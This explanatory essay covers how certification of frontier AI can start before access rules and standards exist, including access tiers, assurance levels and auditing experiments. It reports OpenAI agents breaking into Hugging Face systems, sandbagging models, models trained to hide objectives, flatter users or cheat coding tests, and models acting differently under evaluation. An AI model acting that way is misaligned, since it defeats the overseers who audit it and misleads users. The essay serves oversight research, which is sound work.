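# How certification of frontier AI can begin before access and standards are in place

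## The deadlock between access and standards

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and developers are the companies that train them. People who depend on these models, or worry about them, have few ways to judge whether a developer's safety measures work. Other industries met a similar problem with certification, in which an outside body examines a product or company and formally states that it meets certain requirements. Certification of frontier AI has hardly begun. The outside examiners say they cannot write sound requirements until they have seen inside the companies, and the companies hesitate to give them access before knowing what those requirements will be. Yet customers, insurers and lawmakers want assessments now.

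### Terms and parties

An electric kettle can illustrate the terms used here. A standard is a published set of requirements that applies to every maker, such as limits on how hot the handle may become and how much current may leak through the casing. Criteria are what a particular assessment judges against. They are usually the standard, but a laboratory could agree to check only the maker's claim that the kettle switches off within ten seconds of boiling, and that claim would then be the criterion. Certification is the laboratory's formal statement that the kettle meets the criteria. A consumer magazine that buys a dozen kettles in a shop and ranks them publishes a rating, which requires nobody's cooperation. An audit also examines the company. The auditor visits the factory, reads the test records and checks whether the kettles coming off the line match the tested sample. Accreditation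 is official recognition that a laboratory is competent and independent enough to certify.

The kettle maker faces no deadlock. The standard was there before the kettle, the laboratory can take the kettle apart on its bench, and little that it learns would help a rival. Certification can even be voluntary. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point to Underwriters Laboratories, an American organisation that tests consumer products, as evidence that companies will pay for certification if buyers avoid goods without it. They describe a very different situation in AI at the end of 2025. Most evaluators of frontier models had the same access as an ordinary user, standards were in their infancy, and deeper examinations usually ran under confidential, one-off contracts. (Several of the paper's authors work for assessment organisations, which stand to gain from more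 auditing.)

Besides developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, certification involves four parties: assessors, governments, insurers and customers. Assessors are mostly small specialist bodies. METR tests how far AI systems can act on their own, and Apollo Research tests whether models scheme against their developers. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, estimates that there are a few dozen assessors worldwide. Governments test some models themselves before release, and they can also decide who may work as an auditor and what happens to auditors who mislead. Insurers need data about a risk before they can price it, and some now exclude AI-related harm altogether. Customers, especially businesses and public agencies, would rather rely on one shared assessment than each attempt their own.

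Demand for independent reviews has outpaced the means to carry them out. In September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies signed a one-page accord with President Trump that lists independent evaluation among four safety measures. The accord did not specify how to carry out the reviews, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public*.

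### Why assessors wait

A safety threshold sets a limit on a test result, and it is only as good as the link between that result and the harm. In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large developers, describes several ways this link can fail. A test of knowledge about pathogens may measure general microbiology rather than the ability to make a weapon. "Capture the flag" exercises, in which a model breaks into a prepared computer system to find a hidden string, may measure skill at puzzles more than skill at real attacks. A test can also be too easy to give any warning, or so hard that it misses a dangerous ability the model already has. A reviewer needs the test specifications, scoring rules and statistical methods to tell which of these has happened, and the developer holds all of them.

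Requirements about what happens inside the company are harder still to write from outside. Suppose a draft standard said that a developer's monitoring software must catch 95 per cent of harmful actions by the AI agents it uses internally. The drafter would have to know what those agents do, which of their actions matter, what the monitor can see and who reads the alerts. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, observe that most outside evaluation has tested models through an external interface, which does not reveal any of this. One METR employee spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. A committee working from published documents would probably not have thought to write a requirement about them.

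Assessors may not know what to ask for until they are inside the company. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and researchers from the safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research went to OpenAI to investigate. They had planned two days but needed six, spread over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had noticed gaps in the data.

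Early norms tend to stick, so it is risky for assessors to publish a standard now and correct it later, as software developers often do. Brundage and colleagues expect the first habits around access and disclosure to act as a kind of soft law that limits what formal oversight can later demand, and they worry that auditing could become box-ticking. An assessor that certifies against the wrong threshold also endorses a model that may do harm.

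Assessors also cannot rely solely on what developers publish. Brundage and colleagues argue that an outsider often cannot tell under what conditions a developer ran an evaluation, whether the result holds elsewhere, or whether the developer softened or withheld bad findings. They expect the problem to grow because developers may keep their most dangerous systems for internal use, where tests of public products will not find them, and may publish less about known risks to avoid instructing criminals.

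The assessors' position still has a weakness, because even competent, well-meaning assessors who are given access may not be able to develop sound standards. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that researchers have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said in the same NPR report that it is very hard to know whether results mean much outside the test settings.

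### Why developers wait

The developers' best-known worry is intellectual property. Two people familiar with the negotiations of October 2026 told Reuters that the companies feared evaluators working on their premises could carry proprietary information to rivals. The parties discussed having employees watch the evaluators, and barring anyone placed at one developer from working at another at the same time. Withholding only the secrets would be simpler but often fails, because what a developer regards as its crucial property can be what an assessor needs to judge a model's risk. This leads to disputes over redaction, the removal of confidential material from a report before publication.

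A developer may trust an assessor's intentions and still doubt that the assessor's computers are secure. The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to receive only the minimum information necessary, with protection for training data and for model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model and would let a thief run a copy of it. It also wants assessors to prove that they can handle privileged access before they get any. This creates a smaller deadlock in a young field, because an assessor can hardly build a record of keeping secrets before somebody trusts it with one.

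Developers also worry about legal exposure. Charnock and colleagues list among their concerns that assessors will uncover improprieties, with consequences for reputation and in court, and that a court may compel disclosure of the findings. The concern has some basis. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California sued OpenAI over safety incidents in the same week that the company's agreements with four outside assessors became public. The state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Brundage and colleagues think audits can also help a developer in court, by documenting that it took reasonable care. Whether an assessment does more to help or hurt the developer probably depends on whether a standard exists. A good report based on a recognised standard shows that the developer did what could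 be expected of it, whereas a report without one can list faults but gives no basis for saying how many are acceptable.

This is why developers want to know the test first. According to Reuters, OpenAI says developers and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing begins. A developer that cannot learn the test in advance tends to keep a veto instead. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI lets OpenAI withhold information for reasons of technical infeasibility, security risk or intellectual property (the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI). Terms that broad look evasive and may be. But OpenAI itself pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no standards exist for this kind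 of evaluation, and a cautious lawyer would write the same terms for a client in that position.

Developers also lose opportunities by denying assessors access. A developer with a credible assessment can win government contracts and cautious business customers, and can give insurers a basis for underwriting. Without assessments, Brundage and colleagues warn, the market suffers from adverse selection, because a careless developer can make the same claims as a careful one without spending as much on precautions. The careful developer therefore has the most reason to want an assessment before any standard exists, but going first takes staff time and carries risk.

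### The deadlock as a game

A simple game can model the deadlock. A developer can grant access or wait, and the assessors can commit to published criteria or wait. The payoffs below are illustrative, chosen for easy arithmetic. Each cell gives the developer's payoff first.

| | Assessors commit | Assessors wait |
|---|---|---|
| Developer opens up | 4, 4 | −3, 0 |
| Developer waits | 0, −3 | 0, 0 |

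If the developer gives access and the assessors commit to a standard, each gains 4. The developer gets a certificate that customers believe, and the assessors get a standard based on evidence. If both wait, nothing changes. A developer that gives access alone loses 3, because it has taken all the risks and has no recognised result. Assessors who commit alone also lose 3, because they have staked their credibility on thresholds they could not check.

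Both sides moving and both sides waiting are stable outcomes, because in either case neither side gains by changing its choice alone. Both would prefer to move together, which is the top left cell. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and its outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do. Let p be the developer's estimate of the chance that the assessors will match its move. Opening up is worth 4p − 3(1 − p) on average and waiting is worth 0, so the developer moves if p is greater than 3/7, or about 43 per cent.

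A developer that thought a match as likely as not would meet that threshold and go ahead. But the threshold rises with the possible loss. For a loss of L it is L/(4 + L), so a developer that fears the theft of its weights and puts the loss at 12 will want to be 75 per cent sure of a match. The parties can lower the threshold by dividing the move into stages. If the developer risks a loss of only 1 at the first stage and goes on only if the assessors match it, the threshold falls to 20 per cent.

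The threshold falls to 1/5 only if an unwilling partner reveals itself at the first stage, which is a strong assumption. For the developer, an unwilling assessor is one that will leak, publish carelessly, or never commit to criteria. Such an assessor might behave well through every early stage and fail the developer only at the last one, when the full 3 is at risk. If all unwilling partners do this, the developer learns nothing from the early stages and the threshold returns to 3/7. If half of them do, the average loss from an unwilling partner is 2 and the threshold is 1/3. Assessors face the same risk from developers. A developer may share harmless material generously, take public credit for cooperating, and refuse access when an assessment comes near something damaging.

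Making the first stage smaller does not necessarily help. If the developer risks only 0.1 but the stage catches just one in four unwilling partners, the threshold is about 0.36, well above the 1/5 for the riskier stage that catches them all. The first stage has to carry little enough risk for the developer to try it, but still be demanding enough to reveal unwilling partners.

Some people close to the industry would reject these payoffs. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" over evaluators. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that without standards, developers control the access that evaluators depend on, and so have leverage over what evaluators report. On this view, a developer benefits from waiting, because it keeps its own secrets while assessors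 build a standard on another developer's disclosures. If the payoff for that outcome, in the bottom left cell, is 5 instead of 0, waiting beats opening up for every value of p, even with a first-stage loss of 1. Small steps alone can't fix that. Somebody has to change the payoffs, through a law, a purchasing rule or an insurer's refusal to cover a developer without an assessment. Which version of the game is closer to the truth probably differs between companies, and a developer's public support for outside review doesn't show which one applies, since that support is easy to give under either.

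### Hold-up

The loss of 3 corresponds to what economists call the hold-up problem. One party has to make an investment that is worth little outside the relationship, and the contract does not cover everything that may happen afterwards. Once the first party has invested, the other can reopen the terms. A party that foresees this invests too little or not at all. The standard example is a supplier that would have to build special tooling for a single customer.

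One reason the parties don't write a better contract is that working out every contingency takes effort. In an analysis of investment in a partnership or new venture, the economist Faure-Grimaud assumes that both agents must spend effort thinking through the right decision in each situation that might arise. Once that effort is counted, the best contract is generally incomplete. An agreement on access to a frontier developer is an extreme case, because nobody can list beforehand the files an assessor will need or the findings that will prove awkward.

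Both sides make investments that leave them exposed. The developer discloses information it cannot take back, since an engineer who has seen how a training run works will still know it after the engagement ends. The assessor invests in staff, in tests for one company's systems, and in its reputation. Assessors have already had terms shrink or felt pressure from them. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, agreed on five business days with OpenAI's Astra model and reduced its scope to fit, but got only four. NPR noted that AEF-1, a voluntary set of minimum conditions for evaluations, treats at least 20 as often necessary. (AEF-1 covers how an evaluation should run, but not what a developer must achieve to pass.) METR and Redwood stood by their findings on the Hugging Face incident and praised the access they eventually had, but acknowledged that the risk of deterring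 developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report. Developers' control over future invitations was enough to have this effect without a threat.

Agreeing terms in advance removes some of this, but not the part that the parties did not foresee. Charnock and colleagues recommend agreeing terms for access rights, information handling, independence and legal protection.

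### Starting small

Where a contract cannot provide the assurance, experience with the other side sometimes can. In *Starting small and renegotiation* (1999), the economist Joel Watson models a long-term partnership in which neither side knows whether the other is trustworthy. The partners jointly choose how much to put at stake, and each decides individually over time whether to cooperate or betray the other. In one equilibrium they start with low stakes, and Watson shows that only this equilibrium survives a strong condition on renegotiation, roughly that the partners should not later want to replace their plan with another. *Starting Small and Commitment* examines the most efficient equilibria. The stakes generally grow there too, trustworthy and untrustworthy partners separate quickly, and two trustworthy partners can cooperate however pessimistic they were about each other at first.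 The illustrative game gives a limited version of this result, since the threshold L/(4 + L) approaches zero as the first loss shrinks, provided exposure is certain.

According to a research summary on the grants database Grantome, a party with nothing to gain from long-term cooperation may be induced to cheat early, while the stakes are low. The summary gives the example of arms reduction, where countries rarely conclude a huge agreement at once because a country that kept its side while the other cheated would face disaster. Instead, they begin with a few issues and add more. How quickly the stakes rise matters, because an untrustworthy partner compares what it can gain by cheating now with what it could gain by cheating later, discounted for the delay, and will wait if the stakes are about to jump.

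Andreoni and Samuelson (2006) studied this last-stage problem experimentally in *Building rational cooperation*. Pairs of subjects played two rounds of a prisoners' dilemma, in which each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate. The total at stake was fixed, but the split between the rounds varied. Andreoni and Samuelson assumed that some people will cooperate if they think the other player is likely enough to do the same, and predicted that moving money into the second round would at first help and then hurt. With less money at risk in the first round, cooperation is worth trying. But people who mean to defect in the end also cooperate at first, so a friendly first round reveals less, and the final temptation is larger. Joint earnings were highest when the second round was worth one and a half to two times the first.

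In *Building rational cooperation on their own*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2018) let the players propose the split, and the computer picked one of the two proposals at random. Over the rounds the players drifted towards the same arrangement. Average earnings peaked with 60 per cent of the stakes in the second round, as they had when the computer set the split, and near that point the pairs earned more than pairs who had the same split imposed on them. This is weak evidence that a schedule of access negotiated by developers and assessors will work better than the same schedule set by a regulator, because the subjects were anonymous and played for small sums with a new partner almost every time. Their losses also ended with the session, whereas a developer whose method leaks cannot make it secret again. The ratio of one and a half to two cannot carry over, because nobody measures access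 in tokens. The more useful lesson is to begin below the full stakes without leaving nearly everything for the end.

*Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment* (Rauch and Watson, 1999), a study of international trade, comes closer to the practical problem. It began from a survey of American buyers, who often placed a small order first with unfamiliar suppliers in developing countries. In the paper's model, a firm that has found a possible partner can invest in a large project at once, run a pilot, or walk away and search again. The pilot costs money, delays the large project, and yields only information. It is worthwhile when the prospects are too good to abandon but too uncertain to justify full investment. A pilot is more attractive when the project is risky and when another partner is costly to find. Both conditions hold for frontier AI, which has few developers and a few dozen assessors.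 But delay does more harm here than in most trades, because models change so fast that an assessment may be out of date within weeks.

Two further points from Rauch and Watson apply almost directly. First, a buyer learns more from a trial order the more closely the order resembles the goods the buyer eventually wants, which counts against limiting pilots to a minor part of a developer's work. Second, a buyer that closely supervises the factory has less need to start with a small order. Developers that seat an employee beside each evaluator are likewise substituting monitoring for a small start.

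Something like starting small is already happening. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, while for new firms it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them as a working relationship formed. In the game, the right to approve reports brings the developer's first-stage loss close to zero, but it also makes the first stage a much weaker test. An assessor that cannot publish without permission cannot show whether it would use its freedom responsibly, and the public learns equally little about how the developer responds to bad news. A narrower right to remove specified secrets, but not to change the conclusions, would put slightly more at risk and reveal much more about both the assessor and the developer.

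Assessment can get started in several ways. Assessors can rate developers from public information, or check a developer's own claims before a common standard exists. Developers can open access in stages, and technical methods can let an assessor test a system without either side revealing its secrets. Developers, assessors and insurers can write a first standard together. Legislators in California and elsewhere can decide by law which duties come first.

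## What assessors need to see, and what each level of access supports

The simplest way for an assessor to find out whether a model can help someone break into a computer network is to send it requests and read the replies, which is called black-box access. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each word it wrote. White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights and its activations, the numbers that pass through the model while it works. An assessor can also ask for things outside the model, such as internal documents, training data and interviews with staff.

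Developers and assessors disagree about how much of this an assessment requires, and existing rules do not settle the question. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for its signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but does not define the word in practical terms. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels, AL1 to AL3, to make it more concrete. Each level combines access to the model, information about it, and time.

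### Three levels of access

AL1 is black-box access, but it gives the assessor much more than a customer gets. Before release, the assessor can query the model, versions saved at different points in training, and a version not trained to refuse harmful requests. It can read the model's step-by-step reasoning and switch off the filters that block dangerous requests and replies. The developer explains how it has configured the model, which sensitive topics the training data covers and how well the safeguards perform, and states whether its own tests produced conflicting results. The assessor has at least 20 business days. It can then report the dangers it found and say that standard tests revealed no others, but not that a more skilled attacker would find no others. Charnock and colleagues think AL1 may suit minor updates and models that pose little risk.

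At AL2 the assessor can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples the assessor chooses. This can bring out abilities that earlier training had only suppressed. The assessor sees how the filters classified each request, along with log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to write a given word. It also controls how the model selects each word and gets a detailed description of the methods behind the developer's own tests.

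Log-probabilities are most useful for measuring rare behaviour. Suppose a model would begin a harmful answer to a certain request once in 10,000 tries. An assessor that sends the request 1,000 times has less than a 10 per cent chance of seeing that answer. With log-probabilities, the assessor can work out how likely the answer is from a single query, provided it knows which opening words to look for and the interface reports their log-probabilities.

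AL2 therefore supports stronger claims about the upper limit of what a model can do and how well its safeguards withstand a determined attack. The assessor still cannot read the full record of the developer's internal tests or trace a behaviour to its cause inside the model.

AL3 provides both. The assessor gets activations and gradients, which show how small changes would alter the model's output, and can examine the filters directly. It also receives a breakdown of the training data, complete internal reports and transcripts, and the rules on which employees may use which systems, and it has more than 20 business days to do the work. The assessor can then check whether the developer's reported results are right and search for behaviour that no prompt has brought out, but it learns little about models outside the engagement. AL3 also carries the greatest risk of leaks. Developers can reduce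 that risk by running the assessor's analyses on their own servers, so that the weights never leave, and perhaps eventually by using secure hardware and cryptographic proofs.

In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues thought developers could clearly provide AL2 access. No outside evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed frontier model. Later that year OpenAI promised "deep access" to its internal models and systems to Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Mother Jones pointed out that nobody had defined "deep access", and that OpenAI's four assessors did not appear to have the employee-like access its chief executive had promised.

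The three levels differ more in depth than in duration. AL1 and AL2 have the same minimum of 20 business days, although the paper also describes AL1 as too short for an assessor to design its own tests. Actual assessments have often been shorter than this minimum. The outside evaluators of two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had about a week.

One kind of access cannot simply replace another. A backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, can be very hard to find from outputs, even for an assessor with the entire training dataset. Documents are also of little use to an assessor with no time to read them. The researchers who investigated OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones reported that the researchers said these agents had significantly worse judgement than people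 and often missed key details.

### Missed dangers and false alarms

More access should reduce both false negatives, where assessors miss a danger that is present, and false positives, where they report one that is not. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes both errors in an exercise led by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. One team prepared five models. Two were sandbagging, meaning they scored worse on some tests than they could have. The other three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to work out which were which by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and measuring some internal activity. It caught one sandbagging model but missed the other, and wrongly accused all three harmless models.

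Customers who rely on a certificate are most at risk from false negatives (dangerous models that pass), and developers from false positives (harmless models that are flagged). How far either should trust a result also depends on how common dangerous models are. Suppose 10 models in 100 are dangerous, and an assessor misses 3 of them and wrongly flags 18 of the 90 harmless ones. It has judged 79 models correctly. Of the 75 models it passes, 3 (4 per cent) are dangerous. Of the 25 it flags, 18 are harmless, so a developer that disputes a bad result will usually be right. Extra time helps reduce both kinds of error, because the assessor can repeat tests that gave odd results.

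The threshold itself can also cause errors. Suppose a draft standard allows the release of any model that solves fewer than 20 per cent of a set of hacking tasks. An outsider tests the public product and gets 10 per cent, so the model passes. The same model might solve 25 per cent with the filters off, and 40 per cent with software that lets it use tools and retry after a failure, though some of that 40 per cent might be tasks it had already seen in training. These figures are invented, but Charnock and colleagues describe most of these effects. Safeguards can hide a model's real abilities, and the software around a model can change its performance significantly without changing the model.

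The outsider's score of 10 per cent mostly measured the filter. That might be the right thing to measure if the worry is what ordinary customers can do today, but not if it is a thief with a stolen copy or an employee using the model without filters. Whoever drafts the standard needs to know how far apart these scores are for current models to choose sensibly, and only the developer has that information. The problem grows as the system under test becomes more complex. Anka Reuel of Stanford told NPR that moving from a single model to a complete system, and then to several AI agents, adds sources of variation to the final result.

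### Four levels of assurance

Access levels describe what an assessor receives. How much confidence a reader can place in a certificate also depends on what the assessor did with that access and what it took on trust. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to express this degree of confidence. The table gives a typical conclusion for each level, adapted from their examples.

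| Level | Time and access | A conclusion it could support | What could still escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, some internal information | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that need sophisticated methods to bring out; any deliberate concealment |
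| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, internal records, interviews across departments | The developer's tests gave the same results when repeated, and it followed its own release procedure | Problems in areas the assessor did not sample; secret training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models, authority to examine anything | The developer has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Sabotaged monitoring; compromised hardware suppliers |
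| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, short-notice inspections, tamper-evident records | The developer has kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

At AAL-1 the assessor largely takes the developer's word for anything it cannot test through queries. It can notice a glaring gap between a safety policy and the documents meant to support it, but it cannot tell whether employees do what the documents say. AAL-2 replaces much of this trust with evidence. The assessor repeats a sample of the developer's tests, reads records of past decisions, and checks most or all of the developer's safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It also confirms that the model it tested is the one the public is using. These checks should expose carelessness and selective reporting. The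 assessor still assumes that its samples are representative and that the developer is not actively deceiving it.

AAL-3 removes most of the sampling, because every activity of the company is in scope and monitoring continues for years. AAL-4 also drops the assumption that the company is honest. In an episode of the podcast *Scaling Laws* (2026), Rozenshtein and Brundage discussed this difficulty as the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose diesel engines ran cleaner when their software detected an emissions test. An assessor at AAL-4 has to look for similar deception. Brundage and colleagues suggest this level could be used to verify an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

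They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI, mainly because assessors can already do it. A few assessments had reached that level by January 2026. Some other professions would not call such a limited examination an audit, but it gives outsiders more evidence than the developer's own account. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the most advanced developers, whose mistakes could do more harm. They expected it to become feasible in early to mid-2026 if the parties invested in common methods and in protecting intellectual property. AAL-3 seemed very difficult at best, and AAL-4 infeasible. They estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that AAL-1 costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year.

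This argument rests on what is practical and does not show that AAL-2 is enough. An AAL-2 assessment could miss a developer that lies systematically, so it would do little to reassure a government worried about that. Brundage and colleagues leave open which level suits which systems.

The two scales are easy to confuse because both run roughly from black-box to white-box access. An assessor that spends six weeks with complete access to one model has AL3 access. But it may know nothing about the developer's other models, its computing hardware or how its managers decide on releases, so its conclusions about the company could still deserve only limited assurance. The boundaries between levels also differ. AAL-1 includes logits, the raw scores behind each choice of word, which Charnock and colleagues class as grey-box information. A certificate that mentions "level 2" without naming the scale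 could easily mislead readers.

### The hidden-objective experiment

As far as was publicly known in January 2024, outside assessments of leading private models consisted mainly of black-box testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compared this to judging software without reading or modifying its source code. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so the results depend heavily on which questions the assessor thinks of. An assessor who can query only the finished product cannot test the filters separately from the model. A developer that learns the questions in advance can also correct those answers without fixing the underlying flaw.

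Casper and colleagues wanted assessors to have white-box access and "outside-the-box" access, which covers code, training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. They supported this with existing research on individual techniques, but did not compare assessors who had different levels of access to the same model.

In a 2025 experiment reported in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue an objective that it would not reveal. The objective was to please reward models, the automated scorers that developers use in training, even where the scorers were wrong. Four teams that knew nothing about this examined the model for worrying behaviour and its causes. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. The teams' methods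 included interpreting activations, manipulating prompts and analysing the training data, according to Techzine's *Anthropic unveils audit agents to detect AI misalignment*.

The experiment is good evidence that access matters, but it doesn't show which kind of access matters. The fourth team lacked both the weights and the training data, so either could have made the difference. It was also the only team without them, and may have been less skilled or less lucky. If the training data made the difference, developers should hand over more documents and records, which assessors can use without looking inside a model.

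Anthropic later published a replica of the model, built on a freely available Meta model. Simple black-box methods again failed to find the objective. Inside the replica, a feature related to reinforcement learning (the trial-and-error training that uses such scorers) was active when the model exploited the scorers' biases. But nobody repeated the contest between teams, so the researchers could not tell whether this feature would have led an assessor to the objective.

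The sandbagging exercise shows more clearly which access helped. In a second phase, the same team had 80 more person-hours and permission to train the five models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question brought out the full performance of every sandbagging model. The team now found the sandbagging model it had missed earlier, but it still classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because the training sometimes improved harmless models too.

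That last result is less discouraging for certification than it sounds, because to judge how dangerous a model could be, an assessor has to find its full ability but doesn't necessarily have to establish whether the model was concealing it. Fine-tuning worked well for finding full ability but poorly for detecting concealment. It is also part of AL2, so developers could provide it without giving assessors full access to the model. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one team and a handful of models. Taylor and colleagues also warn that sandbagging they installed deliberately may be easier to undo than sandbagging that emerges by itself.

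### How much outputs can reveal

There is still a good case for black-box assessment. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that it should be the minimum for any audit. Assessors can choose their own queries, repeat them easily, and use the same approach on models with different designs. The results come from the actual system rather than a description of it. Black-box testing would also be the easiest way out of the deadlock, because it exposes the fewest secrets.

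Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest recent evidence for this view in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and then trained them not to reveal it. An AI investigator examined each model using ordinary conversation and usually one additional tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any was right.

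With conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts. With the three best tools, it succeeded in 52 to 58 per cent. All three were black-box tools in which a second AI system wrote many varied prompts. White-box tools raised success from about 40 to 47 per cent on the easiest models, but slightly reduced it on models with the more robust training against disclosure.

One of the 14 behaviours was to give Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise and treat everyone else normally. The investigator rarely noticed this in conversation, and no white-box tool helped. One black-box tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, and the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator therefore compared how the model treated people from different companies, and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one model and 14 of 16 on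 another that had acquired it through different training.

These results show that white-box access does not automatically help, but the successful tools still required more access than an ordinary customer has. They made the model write as the user, and also made it begin a reply with chosen words or continue raw text outside the chat format. A normal chat window allows none of this. The results therefore support AL1 more than they support testing public products.

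The results also depend partly on the investigator. Some models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only satisfied the test cases. A white-box tool revealed internal features related to programming competitions, but the investigator fell back on generic coding questions and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues think the choice of tools may matter less as investigators become more capable. Black-box tools did not solve the hardest cases either. On the most resistant group of models, the average success rate across tools was 22 per cent, and no tool improved on plain conversation by more than about two percentage points.

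*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) examined more closely when internal access helps. The researchers trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. In one example, a model breaks a safety policy when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is high. When asked to explain their decisions, some models gave the true rule and some confidently gave a false one. Others had not been trained to explain. An AI assessor saw ten decisions and had to predict others.

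When the explanations were true, asking for them worked at least as well as any white-box method. When they were false or missing, gradient-based methods improved the predictions by three to five percentage points, while several other white-box methods gave no reliable benefit. The paper also sets a mathematical limit on the gain. The best possible accuracy rises by at most √(I/2), where I is the information a white-box tool provides about the model's next decision beyond what the outputs and explanations already reveal. If the tool reveals nothing new, even the deepest access gives no gain. An I of 0.005 nats (the natural units of information theory) allows a gain of at most five percentage points.

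Both studies used behaviours that researchers had planted. *AuditBench* notes that these may be easier to find than behaviours that arise more diffusely in training, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that an interpretability tool's benefit on planted behaviours may not carry over to natural ones. So a white-box tool that scores poorly in these tests might do better or worse on a real frontier model.

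Black-box assessment is most vulnerable when a model behaves differently under examination. In a practice round with simple models, Taylor and colleagues found that black-box methods mostly worked. The methods failed in the main exercise, where the opposing team had trained its sandbagging models to imitate a weaker model, so their behavior in the test was a poor guide to what they could do elsewhere. Today's models may well be easier to catch, because the opposing team was trying to deceive, as a malicious developer might. But several frontier models already behave differently when being tested, and an assessor who is certifying a model's honesty cannot assume it.

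Outputs are therefore much better evidence that a danger exists than that it doesn't. An assessor that gets working attack code from a model can report it without access to the weights, and the developer can hardly object that the assessor saw too little. If the assessor gets nothing, the model may lack the ability, the prompts may have been poor, or the model may have been holding back. An assessor with AL1 access can therefore issue a convincing warning, but it has to word a favourable certificate narrowly, naming the versions it tested, the methods it used and the time it had.

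An assessor cannot learn by querying a model how well its developer protects the weights, which models the developer runs only internally, or whether its managers overruled the safety staff before a release. These facts can matter more than anything in the public product. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier developers have had research-related intellectual property stolen, and that a thief with a copy of the weights could run the model without the developer's safeguards. To judge that risk, an assessor has to examine the company's security and talk to the people responsible for it.

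## Rating developers from public information

A developer that gives assessors no access still publishes safety policies, model documentation and terms of use, and journalists write about its failures. A rater can grade this material without the developer's permission. The rater first publishes its indicators, each a question with a rule for what counts as an answer, such as whether the developer discloses how much computing power the final training run used. It then searches the public record and scores each developer. It gives no credit for an indicator if it finds no information, whatever the reason. It sends draft scores to the developers, who can point to documents it missed or publish new ones. After releasing the results, it repeats the process.

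Rating developers from public information lets assessors act before developers do, with little risk. Assessors would need inside knowledge to set a sensible limit on a model's hacking ability, but anyone can check whether the developer has published its own limit.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, scored ten companies that make foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. Each company could earn one point on each of 100 indicators, which covered the resources that go into a model, the model itself, and its distribution and use. The average score was 37 and the highest was 54. But for 82 of the indicators, at least one company had published enough to earn the point, so the others could evidently have published most of what they withheld.

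The second edition, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), kept the same indicators but asked companies to write their own reports. Fourteen of 19 did, and the average score rose to 58. Companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Some disclosures were minor, such as several companies clarifying that they used no human labour to create training data, but others revealed for the first time how much computing power companies' main models had needed. This is the best evidence that a rating can lead companies to disclose information even when the raters have no formal power.

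Companies responded less well to the third edition. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies and received seven reports. They scored six more companies, including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, from public documents.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
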